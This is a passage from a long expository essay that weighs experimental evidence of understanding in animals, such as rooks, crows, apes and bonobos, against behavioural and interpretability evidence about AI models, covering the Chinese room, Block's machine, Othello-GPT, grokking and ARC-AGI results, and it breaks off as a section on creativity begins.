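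In 1994 Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave this task to four capuchin monkeys, and only one, Roberta, learned to solve it reliably. The researchers then turned the tube over so that the trap was on top, where it could catch nothing, but Roberta kept avoiding it. She seems to have followed a rule about which end of the tube was farther from the food. Two of five chimpanzees solved the task the following year, and did well even when the researchers moved the trap so that Roberta's rule would have failed. But they could still have learned to push food away from the trap without knowing why. When Daniel Povinelli later turned the trap upwards for a chimpanzee called Megan, she kept avoiding it, as Roberta had.

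Turning the tube over is a poor second step, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap and might do so even if it understood traps perfectly. When Francisco Silva and colleagues gave the problem to human adults in 2005, the adults also avoided the harmless trap.

In 2006 Amanda Seed and colleagues designed a better test for rooks, which don't normally use tools in the wild. The stick was already in the tube, so a rook only had to choose which way to pull it. Each tube had two traps, only one of which worked. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap, and kept avoiding it when the researchers changed the design of the harmless one. However, the working trap looked the same in both tubes, so the birds could have learned to avoid it by its appearance.

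The researchers therefore removed the familiar working trap and put the two harmless ones together. One was a bottomless hole that let food fall out of the tube and into reach. The other had a cover, so food slid across it to the end. In one version, stoppers blocked both ends of the tube, so the rook could get the food only by moving it towards the hole. In another, the tube sat so low that food got stuck in the hole, and the rook had to move the food the other way. A rook could not solve both versions by following a rule about how a trap looked. One of the seven rooks, Guillem, solved both.

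Luck is a possible explanation, because if seven rooks all guessed on ten trials each, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would get eight or more right. Guillem passed two different tests, which makes luck much less likely, but one bird is still weak evidence about rooks in general.

Later studies had similar results. In 2009 Seed's team gave eight chimpanzees a trap problem that they could solve with their fingers. All eight learned it within 100 trials, so having to use a stick had probably hidden some of their ability in earlier experiments. Only one transferred what it had learned to two new versions that shared no visual cue. In the same year, Alex Taylor and colleagues reported that three of six New Caledonian crows solved a trap tube, and that the same three also avoided a hole in a table, although this task looked quite different from the tube. A general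 rule against moving food towards holes would explain the crows' success but not Guillem's.

### Stones in a tube of water

Crows can raise the water in a tube by dropping in stones until floating food comes within reach. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2014) tested what six New Caledonian crows understood about this by giving them a series of choices. The crows preferred water-filled tubes to sand-filled ones, objects that sank to objects that floated, solid objects to hollow ones, and high water levels to low ones. They did not prefer a narrow tube to a wide one, although each stone raises the water more in a narrow tube. They also failed with a U-shaped tube in which a stone dropped into one arm raised the food in the other through a hidden connection.

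A much simpler account explains most of these results. Each time a crow drops a stone into the right tube, the food visibly moves a little closer, and that may be enough to make the bird do it again. This also explains why the crows failed with the U-tube, where the stone went in at one place and the food rose at another. But a person who couldn't see the connection between the tubes might well be puzzled too.

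Follow-up work has mostly favoured the simpler account. Later in 2014, Corina Logan and colleagues used redesigned equipment and found that crows could tell apart tubes holding different volumes of water. They also reported the first success on a U-tube by a non-human animal. But they found no evidence that crows infer a hidden cause, and their results cast doubt on some earlier findings about how crows choose between objects. Two later analyses of the published experiments, by Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind in 2017 and by Laura Hennefield and colleagues in 2018, concluded that the birds were learning by trial and error, whereas an animal that understood the problem should have chosen well from the start.

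### What apes expect a mistaken person to do

Chimpanzees certainly seem to grasp that other animals and people have goals. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a man fed a chimpanzee, then stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzees normally rushed to that bucket ahead of him. If a walkie-talkie had just crackled in the same direction, they tended to stay where they were for longer, apparently because they expected him to answer it. He moved the same way each time, so the chimpanzees weren't responding to his movement alone.

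It is much harder to show that an ape understands a false belief. In the classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally will look in the basket must be thinking about what Sally believes, since the marble isn't there. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* distinguishes tests like this one, which require an answer in words, from tests in which the subject acts and tests in which researchers only record where the subject looks.

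For years apes failed every false-belief test. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tracked their eyes instead. In one film, a person in an ape costume hides a stone under one of two boxes while a man watches. The costumed character moves the stone to the second box, either while the man is still watching or after he has left, and then takes it away while he is gone. The man comes back and reaches out midway between the boxes. The apes know that both boxes are empty, so they can't simply be looking at where the stone is.

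Thirty apes saw this film. Of the 22 that looked at either box as the man reached, 17 looked first at the one where he had last seen the stone. Random choices would produce a result at least this lopsided only about 2 per cent of the time. Twelve human adults who saw only the man's movements couldn't tell from them which way he would go. An earlier film, in which the man hunted for the character among haystacks, had produced only a weak trend. When the researchers showed it to the same apes again, 19 looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other. That difference could easily be chance, although the two sets of results together passed the usual statistical threshold.

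The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes weren't thinking about the man's mind. They might have linked his bright green shirt in memory with the box that held the stone when he was last on screen, and looked at that box when the shirt reappeared. *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) checked this by replacing the man with a green semicircle. Only 22 of 43 apes looked at either box, and 14 of those 22 looked first at the box that held the stone when the shape was last present.

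The researchers took this as evidence against Heyes because 14 out of 22 is not significantly better than chance, but it isn't significantly worse than 17 out of 22 either. The share of apes that looked at either box fell from 73 to 51 per cent, which is some reason to think the man mattered to them as a person. But the control doesn't rule out that memory cues produced part of the original effect.

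The apes might also have known a rule about behaviour, such as that people search where they were facing when an object disappeared. Kano et al. (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, tested this with two barriers that looked alike from a distance, though one was opaque and the other was see-through close up. Each ape handled only one kind, then watched a film of a man behind such a barrier. Only apes that had found the barrier opaque expected him to act on a false belief. This is a proper transfer test, because nothing in the film showed whether the man could see through the barrier. By contrast, *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a related experiment in which dogs failed to use what they had learned about a new barrier to work out what someone else could see.

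Apes have also passed a test that required them to act. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (David Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017), apes could help a person who was trying to open a box, and they helped differently depending on whether the person knew where an object was. An ape could do this by assuming that people want whatever they last saw in the place they are searching. That requires some grasp of goals and of seeing, but perhaps not the idea that a belief can be false.

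Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2017), in *Eye tracking uncovered great apes' ability to anticipate*, thought that recording eye movements was one reason apes had passed this test after failing earlier ones. But the films were based on a test for human infants, and in 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues reported that several tests of this kind did not replicate reliably in people. If adults, who understand false beliefs, don't always look where the theory predicts, a few apes looking at the right box is weaker evidence than it first seems.

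### Three bonobos and a hidden grape

Understanding that someone is ignorant of something is simpler than understanding that they believe something false, but researchers have questioned whether any nonhuman primate understands even ignorance. Apes could have produced many of the earlier results by noticing only what others know. For example, a chimpanzee can avoid food that a rival has seen without having any idea of what the rival doesn't know.

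Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, gave three male bonobos a reason to respond to a person's ignorance. An assistant hid food under one of three cups while the bonobo watched. A man sitting opposite would give the bonobo the food if he could find it. In half of the test trials he watched the hiding through a window in a screen, and in the other half a solid screen blocked his view. He then waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was.

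Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. When the man hadn't seen the food, their odds of pointing were more than three times as high, and they pointed sooner. One of them, Nyota, pointed much less when he had no partner in front of him, so he wasn't merely reaching for the food. The primatologist Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect.

A simpler explanation is that training had taught the bonobos not to point when the setup looked a certain way. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, points out that they had first had many trials in which a man who saw the food being hidden handed it over without their pointing. When the screen was solid, a bonobo that didn't point got food only a third of the time, because the man had to guess. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos changed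 their behaviour over the test trials, which counts against learning during the test but not before it. In an earlier task by Tauzin and colleagues that needed no practice, apes changed how they pointed, but only human infants did so in a way that gave an ignorant partner more useful information.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence the man, but question whether they had any idea what was in his mind. Suppose you are chained up in a dungeon, with the key outside the window, and a stranger walks past. You would bang on the glass and point at the key even if you had no idea what the stranger knew. The bonobos may likewise have pointed because they had no expectation about what the man would do.

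Royka and Santos also propose an experiment that would decide between the two. An ape that understands ignorance should expect an ignorant person to look for information, and should be surprised if he picks the right hiding place out of fifty on his first try. An ape with no view of the person's mind would expect nothing in particular. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, argue that an understanding of ignorance fits better with the other research on apes. They agree that their experiment alone can't rule out the alternative, and they endorse the proposed test.

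### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Someone who understands why they believe something should be able to tell when new information removes a reason for believing it. Philosophers call such information an undermining defeater. If you hear that a shop is open and then learn that your informant meant a different shop, you have lost your reason for thinking the first shop is open, even though you have no evidence that it is closed.

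*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chimpanzees respond to evidence in this way. The study included five experiments with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?*. In the simplest, food was in one of two containers. The chimpanzee got a clue about one container and chose, then got a clue about the other and chose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. The chimpanzees switched much more often when a strong clue followed a weak one than when the order was reversed. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would have switched equally often either way.

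But this could happen simply because a glimpse of food attracts a chimpanzee more than a rattle does. The test with undermined evidence goes further. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a conference abstract from June 2026, describes this test in 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee heard a rattle and chose that container. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In the other version, the chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen. The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen, and the effect was about the same for sounds and sights.

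The leaf makes this a strong test, because a chimpanzee that lost interest in any container with rubbish in it would have switched after the leaf too. A chimpanzee that treated the two objects differently had to take account of what a stone can do and a leaf can't. It might have learned separately that stones and pictures of apples are bad signs, but then it would be a coincidence that both undermined the earlier clue.

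Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence "within a reflective process", meaning that they think about their evidence as evidence. This conclusion is less certain. The philosophers Melis and Monsó, in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, distinguish responding to reasons from reflecting on them. A chimpanzee might think only about the container: something rattled, here is a stone, the stone would rattle, so there may be no food. It would then understand what causes noises without thinking about its own beliefs.

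Other experiments give some support for reflection. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees were more likely to accept it if they hadn't seen where the food went, or if there had been more hiding places. The second result suggests that they were sensitive to how likely they were to be right. But an animal could do this by tracking the chance of getting food, without thinking about its own guess.

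The 2026 abstract also reports a new experiment in which a chimpanzee chose a location and a rival then chose the other one. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the rival had evidence than when only they did. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The comparison also varies both animals' evidence at once, and chimpanzees with no evidence of their own might switch easily whatever the rival has seen. Until someone repeats the experiment with the two factors separated, it adds little to the evidence on whether chimpanzees understand other minds.

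Human children don't always do better. *Nonverbal Rationality?* describes a test of two-year-olds, dogs and pigs in which one informant always indicated the right screen and the other was right only half the time. Later, both informants used a new signal. Neither the children nor the animals became warier of the unreliable informant in particular, according to the summary in *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*. The task differed from the chimpanzees', so the result doesn't show that chimpanzees outdo two-year-olds. But a requirement that persons respond selectively to unreliable evidence might exclude many toddlers.

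### Which kinds of understanding animals have

The evidence that apes understand something is strongest for what others are trying to do, what others can see, and how good a piece of evidence is. In each case, apes have still succeeded when the test was changed so that the obvious shortcuts would fail, and the results of the barrier and stone experiments are especially hard to explain without understanding. The evidence is more mixed for false beliefs, where several kinds of test agree but the looking measure is unreliable. Whether apes understand ignorance as such will remain undecided until someone runs the experiment that Royka and Santos proposed.

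The evidence that animals understand hidden physical causes is much weaker. Most animals that solved the trap and water tasks had probably learned which actions worked, and only a handful, such as the rook Guillem, still succeeded without the familiar cues. But if the question is which individuals meet a condition of personhood, Guillem's success matters even though the other six rooks failed, because Guillem may have understood something about tubes that they didn't.

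None of these experiments shows an animal seeking an explanation for its own sake, or working out in general why tubes trap food. An adult chimpanzee can adjust sensibly to a new situation and, in a fairly demanding sense, understand why a rattle no longer means food. If personhood requires only that much understanding, at least some chimpanzees meet the condition. Requiring the kind of explanation Deutsch has in mind could still exclude them, but it would also exclude every child too young to give one.

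## Whether AI systems understand, judged from outside and inside

Nobody can yet read a crow's reasoning from its brain, so the animal experiments had to infer understanding from behaviour. Researchers can test AI systems the same way, but they can also record and change the numbers inside a system while it works. Two thought experiments from around 1980 each describe something that talks sensibly but understands nothing, which suggests that behaviour alone is not enough to establish understanding.

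### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door, and a rulebook in English tells him which characters to send back based on the shapes of the ones he receives. The rules are so good that his answers could have come from a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand what they mean.

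Searle argued that a computer running a program only handles symbols according to their shapes, as he does in the room. If following the rules doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either, however good the program is.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that he would be aware of any understanding the memorised rules produced. If someone asked him in Chinese for his favourite dish, the answer might name something he has never tasted, which makes it less obvious that the answer is his. The reply doesn't prove that the system understands Chinese, but it shows that Searle's own lack of understanding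 doesn't prove otherwise.

Other critics say that the symbols in the room lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world, and that a robot with cameras and hands could provide that connection. Searle thought the cameras would only supply more symbols. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, cites an argument that large language models might not need a robot's body. According to one theory, an internal state represents whatever it was selected to track, much as hearts are for pumping blood because pumping kept earlier animals alive. Beckmann and Queloz point out that training is also a form of selection. If the theory is right, a state inside a model could be about dogs even if the model has never had sensory contact with one.

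### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. It could pass Turing's test, but it only looks up its answers, so any intelligence in them belongs to the people who wrote the stored conversations.

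One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. If there were only a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation of 30 remarks could go in 1,000^30 = 10^90 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block replied that he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the ability to behave in certain ways, and that even an imaginary machine that behaved in those ways without intelligence would refute that definition.

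He was right about the definition, but the objection still matters in practice. No real machine can hold such a list, so a machine that copes with long, unscripted conversations must work in some other way, and its good behaviour is some evidence of how it might work.

Evidence about how a model computes its answers can address Block's objection but not Searle's. Searle's argument applies to every program, however it works. Block's allows that a machine might understand if it produced the same answers in a better way.

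Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptical view that today's models are real-world approximations of Block's machine. A model trained to predict text might merely count which words follow which, and so complete "The best pet is a" with "dog" more often than with "cat". Behavioural tests can provide some evidence against this view, provided they include cases the model has not seen.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

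In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy puzzle. In one kind, the solver is told that "a b c" changes to "a b d" and must say what "i j k" changes to. Most people say "i j l". Millière cites the study as evidence that the best models match people at reasoning about abstract relations.

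But the ordinary alphabet and puzzles about it appear throughout a model's training text. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore tested people and models with scrambled alphabets. If "e" and "m" swap places, the letter after "l" is "e", so the same change turns "j k l" into "j k e". Someone relying on the familiar order would answer "j k m". Researchers use the same kind of transfer test on animals. People still did well, but the scores of GPT-3 and two of its successors fell sharply. The models could usually give the next letter in the new order, so the drop wasn't simply due to a failure to process the instructions.

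Webb's team replied that the new puzzles required counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. They reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs solved the puzzles. I think this largely answers the objection for GPT-4, because a system that writes the right program has worked out what the puzzle requires, even if it needs help to carry out the steps. It doesn't answer the objection for GPT-3, which had no such help. All these models are now several generations old, so the dispute is more useful for designing tests than for judging what current systems can do.

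A similar dispute concerned whether GPT-3 could reason about characters' false beliefs in stories. Millière describes a 2023 claim that it did so as well as nine-year-old children, and a later study in which it failed after small changes to the stories. He recommends that researchers use new material, test one ability in several ways and, where possible, control what a model learns from.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni followed the last recommendation in 2023. They trained a small network from scratch on artificial instructions and tested it on combinations they had withheld. Its accuracy and errors resembled people's. The result is relevant to the ability to apply general rules to new combinations, which the Scientific American article on Ibn Sina proposed as a mark of personhood. But they had trained the network on a long stream of tasks that rewarded recombining familiar parts, so the result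 shows that a network can acquire the ability, not that every chatbot has it.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one. A few good questions can therefore expose it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that this reasoning applies to AI models only if they misunderstand in the same ways as people. A model that misunderstands in ways people don't could pass the exam and still lack the concept. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

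To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the models three tasks for each concept they had defined correctly:

- deciding whether something was an example of the concept;
- producing an example that met certain constraints;
- editing an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it.

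Overall, the failure rate was 0.40 both for producing examples and for editing them. For deciding, it was 0.55, but the researchers doubled the error rate on that task so that pure guessing would score 1. The models were actually wrong about 27 or 28 per cent of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then acknowledged that its line didn't rhyme. Models process chunks of written text and don't hear words, so they may find rhyming hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. But a model that can tell when a line doesn't rhyme must have some of the information it needed to write a better one. The researchers took such conflicts to show that the models' concepts were incoherent as well as sometimes wrong.

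The comparison with people depends on the assumption that anyone who can define a concept can use it. This is plausible for haiku but much less so for biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of persisting with something because of what you have already spent on it. The models had to classify posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Plenty of psychology students could define the fallacy and still miss it in a stranger's account of a family quarrel, so people may share some of the models' failures.

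Even so, the results are a reason not to take a good explanation as proof of understanding. These models often described things they couldn't reliably use, the opposite of the woman who lost her speech to a stroke but could still use a kettle. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

### Games without instructions

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish a crystallised understanding of principles, which a model acquires in training, from a fluid understanding, which would let it discover a new principle while working on a problem. The main tests of fluid understanding are the ARC-AGI series. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, for example that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that language models usually find this harder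 than people do. That is now out of date for the original puzzles, since the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, recorded a score of 97.5 per cent in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026).

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses games in which the player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. This makes the test closer than any written exam to the problems that crows and chimpanzees face. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a top AI score of 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent. On 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on another set-up.

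Astra's two scores differ because the two tests used different harnesses. A harness is the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls other tools and keeps track of what has happened so far (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). For comparisons, the foundation uses a standard harness that is the same for every company's model. The other harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of a long game.

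Which score to use depends on whether the question is about the model or the whole system, as in the reply to Searle that the whole system understands. The right figure for comparing models is 62.7 per cent. The higher figure seems fair for judging what a complete system can do, just as a detective who keeps a notebook can still understand a case. This holds only if the extra code helps the model to remember its moves and doesn't tell it how to play.

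A rise this fast makes it hard to argue that language models can't work out an unfamiliar game, but it doesn't show how they do it. Developers may have trained newer models on many similar games, which can teach general habits of exploration or a large stock of tricks. The foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

### Concepts and facts inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz use its findings to describe three levels of understanding. A model may connect different descriptions of one thing (concepts), represent how things in the world are connected (facts), or find a rule that accounts for many facts (principles).

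At the level of concepts, the evidence concerns features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something in the text or picture a model is processing. If a layer of the model has a thousand artificial neurons, their activity at any moment is a list of a thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. A feature seems to be a direction in that space. Much simpler programs showed something like this. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a 2013 program that represented each word as a list of numbers. If you took the list for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", the word nearest the result was "queen".

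Large models seem to hold far more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features. To separate them, researchers train a second network to rebuild the model's activity from a small number of active units, hoping that each unit will match one feature. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and it responded most strongly only to that bridge. Other researchers have warned that the method sometimes finds statistical artefacts, so a well-chosen label doesn't prove that a feature is real.

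The best example at the level of facts is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs, and a move can flip many of the opponent's discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The researchers never gave the model a board or the rules. Its moves were still almost always legal, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had withheld from training. Withholding that opening excluded a quarter of all possible games from the training data.

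To find out whether the model was keeping track of the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a simple program that tries to read a fact from a model's internal activity. The simplest kind computes a score

s = w · x + b

where x is the list of activity values, w is a list of weights that the probe learns from examples, and b is a constant. The dot means that you multiply each activity value by its weight and add up the results. A positive score means that the fact holds, for instance that a certain square is occupied. Simple probes failed when they looked for black and white discs. Neel Nanda and colleagues then tried "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, and could read every square almost perfectly.

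### Why changing a feature is stronger evidence

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may never use it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle won't cause one. Similarly, activity inside a model could vary with the state of the board without affecting the model's moves.

Both teams therefore changed the model's internal record of the board, for example by flipping a disc from black to white, and left the list of moves unchanged. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. If it had relied only on the list of moves, changing the record would have made no difference.

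Anthropic's researchers also intervened on the bridge feature, fixing it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but the Othello result is better evidence of understanding because its researchers could predict which moves the altered record should make legal, and those were the moves they got. Forcing a feature far beyond its usual range may push a model into a state that never otherwise occurs. A conversation that keeps returning to a bridge is also weaker evidence of whether the model can reason about bridges.

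### How a small network learned to add

At the level of principles, the clearest case is a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues used 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. They trained a small one-layer network on some of the possible sums without giving it a rule, and kept the other sums for testing.

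At first the network memorised its examples, as a sceptic would expect. It soon got every training sum right but nearly all of those it hadn't seen wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The rule it had learned, as Beckmann and Queloz explain, treats numbers as angles:

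1. The network represents each number a by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. It stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. It combines the two numbers with the school formula for adding angles, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching formula for sines. This gives the angle for a + b without any separate step for wrapping round.
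3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and chooses the answer with the highest total over several values of k.

For 55 + 71, the answer 13 leaves a difference of 113, which is a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1 for every k. The answer 14 leaves 112, and with k = 1 its cosine is about 0.998, almost the same as for 13. Other values of k separate the two answers more clearly. Adding the cosines for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 with equal weight gives 5 for the answer 13 and about −2 for the answer 14.

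Nobody could have identified this rule from the answers alone, because a complete table of sums would give the same answers. The researchers examined the network's internal numbers, found sine and cosine waves, and worked out how the network combined them. They tested their account by first switching off the parts that carried out the rule, so that the network could rely only on what it had memorised, and then switching off everything else to measure how well the rule worked alone.

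They repeated these tests at different points in training. The rule had begun to form well before the scores on unseen sums rose sharply, and for a while the network used both the rule and the memorised answers. The training also penalised large weights, and this gradually removed the memorised sums, which took more weights to store than the rule did. In these experiments, the networks generalised only with this penalty.

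Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding, since it has replaced a mass of separate facts with the principle that connects them. I think this is half right. The network is clearly unlike Block's machine, and it handles sums it wasn't trained on. But a pocket calculator also adds by a general rule, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Discovering the rule from examples is impressive, but the network couldn't work out what would happen if the loop had 114 numbers. Grimm expects someone who understands to be able to answer "what if" questions of this kind.

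### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions without finding the principle that its trainers hoped for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took their example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he knew that their orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravitation, on which the force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

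F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The team trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted almost perfectly where planets would go next, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, they trained it further on a small sample of forces and had it predict the rest. A model that already relied on masses and distances should need only a few examples to do this well, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

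The researchers then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the model's forces in five samples of solar systems and got a different law each time. One law made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and left out distance. When they gave a comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the formula search found Newton's law from that program's forces in every sample.

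This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the successful program received the relevant quantities directly, while the model would have had to extract them from its internal numbers. A model could contain the right information in a form that a little extra training doesn't make usable. But if understanding means being able to apply what you have grasped to a new case, information the model can't use adds little to its understanding.

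Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello. When they asked one to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong, but the wrong board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had recovered enough of the board to choose a move. This is consistent with the experiments that flipped discs inside Othello-GPT, because a model can use a record of the board to pick moves even if that record is too incomplete to answer other questions, such as who holds more squares.

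The failure with orbits may also be due more to one model's design than to neural networks in general. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of it to how the earlier model received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model started training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together. It never learned an accurate map of space, and without one it could hardly work out distances.

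Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added small errors to the past positions during training so that the model would learn to recover from its own mistakes. When the model was given 100 past positions, probes found the measurements of an ellipse inside it, as if it were using Kepler's method. When it was given only the last two, probes found the gravitational force, with an R² of about 0.999.

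The researchers chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws let you work out a planet's next position from the last two. This choice gave the model a strong hint, though not the law itself. Their evidence also comes from probes, so it shows that the force is present in the model but doesn't show that the model uses it. They didn't change the force inside the model and check whether the planet's predicted path changed, which would be the equivalent of flipping a disc.

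The model given more of the past also predicted better over long stretches, so rewarding accurate prediction doesn't necessarily favour the deeper principle. It would be harsh to say that a model that fits ellipses understands nothing, since Kepler didn't know the law of gravitation either, and he was certainly a person. The experiment shows that a model can predict superbly yet lack one particular kind of understanding, but not that it lacks the understanding that personhood requires.

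### When rules and shortcuts share a system

Large language models contain a mixture of general rules, memorised text and rough shortcuts, and often use several of these at once on the same question. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One process estimates that the answer is about 92, while others work out that it ends in 5. Together these results give 95. When the model completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one process favours sports in general and another favours basketball because of his name.

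The processes help one another in these cases, but they can also conflict. Researchers have found a part of some models that handles the logical form of arguments correctly, but other parts, which respond to how believable the words are, can outweigh it. The models are less likely to accept a valid argument that begins "All apples are vegetations" than one of the same form about edible fruits. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simple shortcuts work well enough when few empty squares remain.

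A correct answer from such a system may therefore come from a rule, a shortcut or both, and we can't tell which from a high score on a set of questions. This matters most when the questions change. Someone who relies on a model because it reasoned well about fruit may get a worse answer about a less familiar subject.

Using shortcuts doesn't by itself show that a system lacks understanding, because people use them too. Millière notes that people and language models both reason better when the content is familiar and plausible. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle behind many cases, whereas language models seem to have no central control over their competing processes. People can do this, but that doesn't show how often they do. A model that reliably checked its quick answers and corrected the bad ones would weaken the contrast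 with people, whatever mechanism it used.

If personhood requires only the capacity to understand, a model that often relies on shortcuts could still qualify. If researchers switched off the shortcuts and the rest of the model answered new questions correctly, that would be good evidence of the capacity, as it was in the network that learned to add. So far they have traced such rules for fairly narrow tasks, such as arithmetic and board games. A model that wins an unfamiliar game probably meets the undemanding standard of adjusting sensibly to a new situation, but nobody has yet shown which of its internal processes produced the win.

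## What creativity is, and how it is tested in animals

Most researchers who study creativity count a product as creative if it is both new and valuable. Novelty isn't enough, because a meaningless string of letters can be new. Immanuel Kant required works of genius to be exemplary as well as original, "since there can be original nonsense". Scientific American's *The Philosophy of Creativity* treats this remark as an early version of the definition.

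The definition is simple enough to apply to a crow. But philosophers dispute both parts of it, and many think it should also include a condition on the creator. Some of the conditions they propose come close to requiring that the creator already be a person, which would make creativity a nearly circular test of personhood.

### New to whom, and valuable in what way

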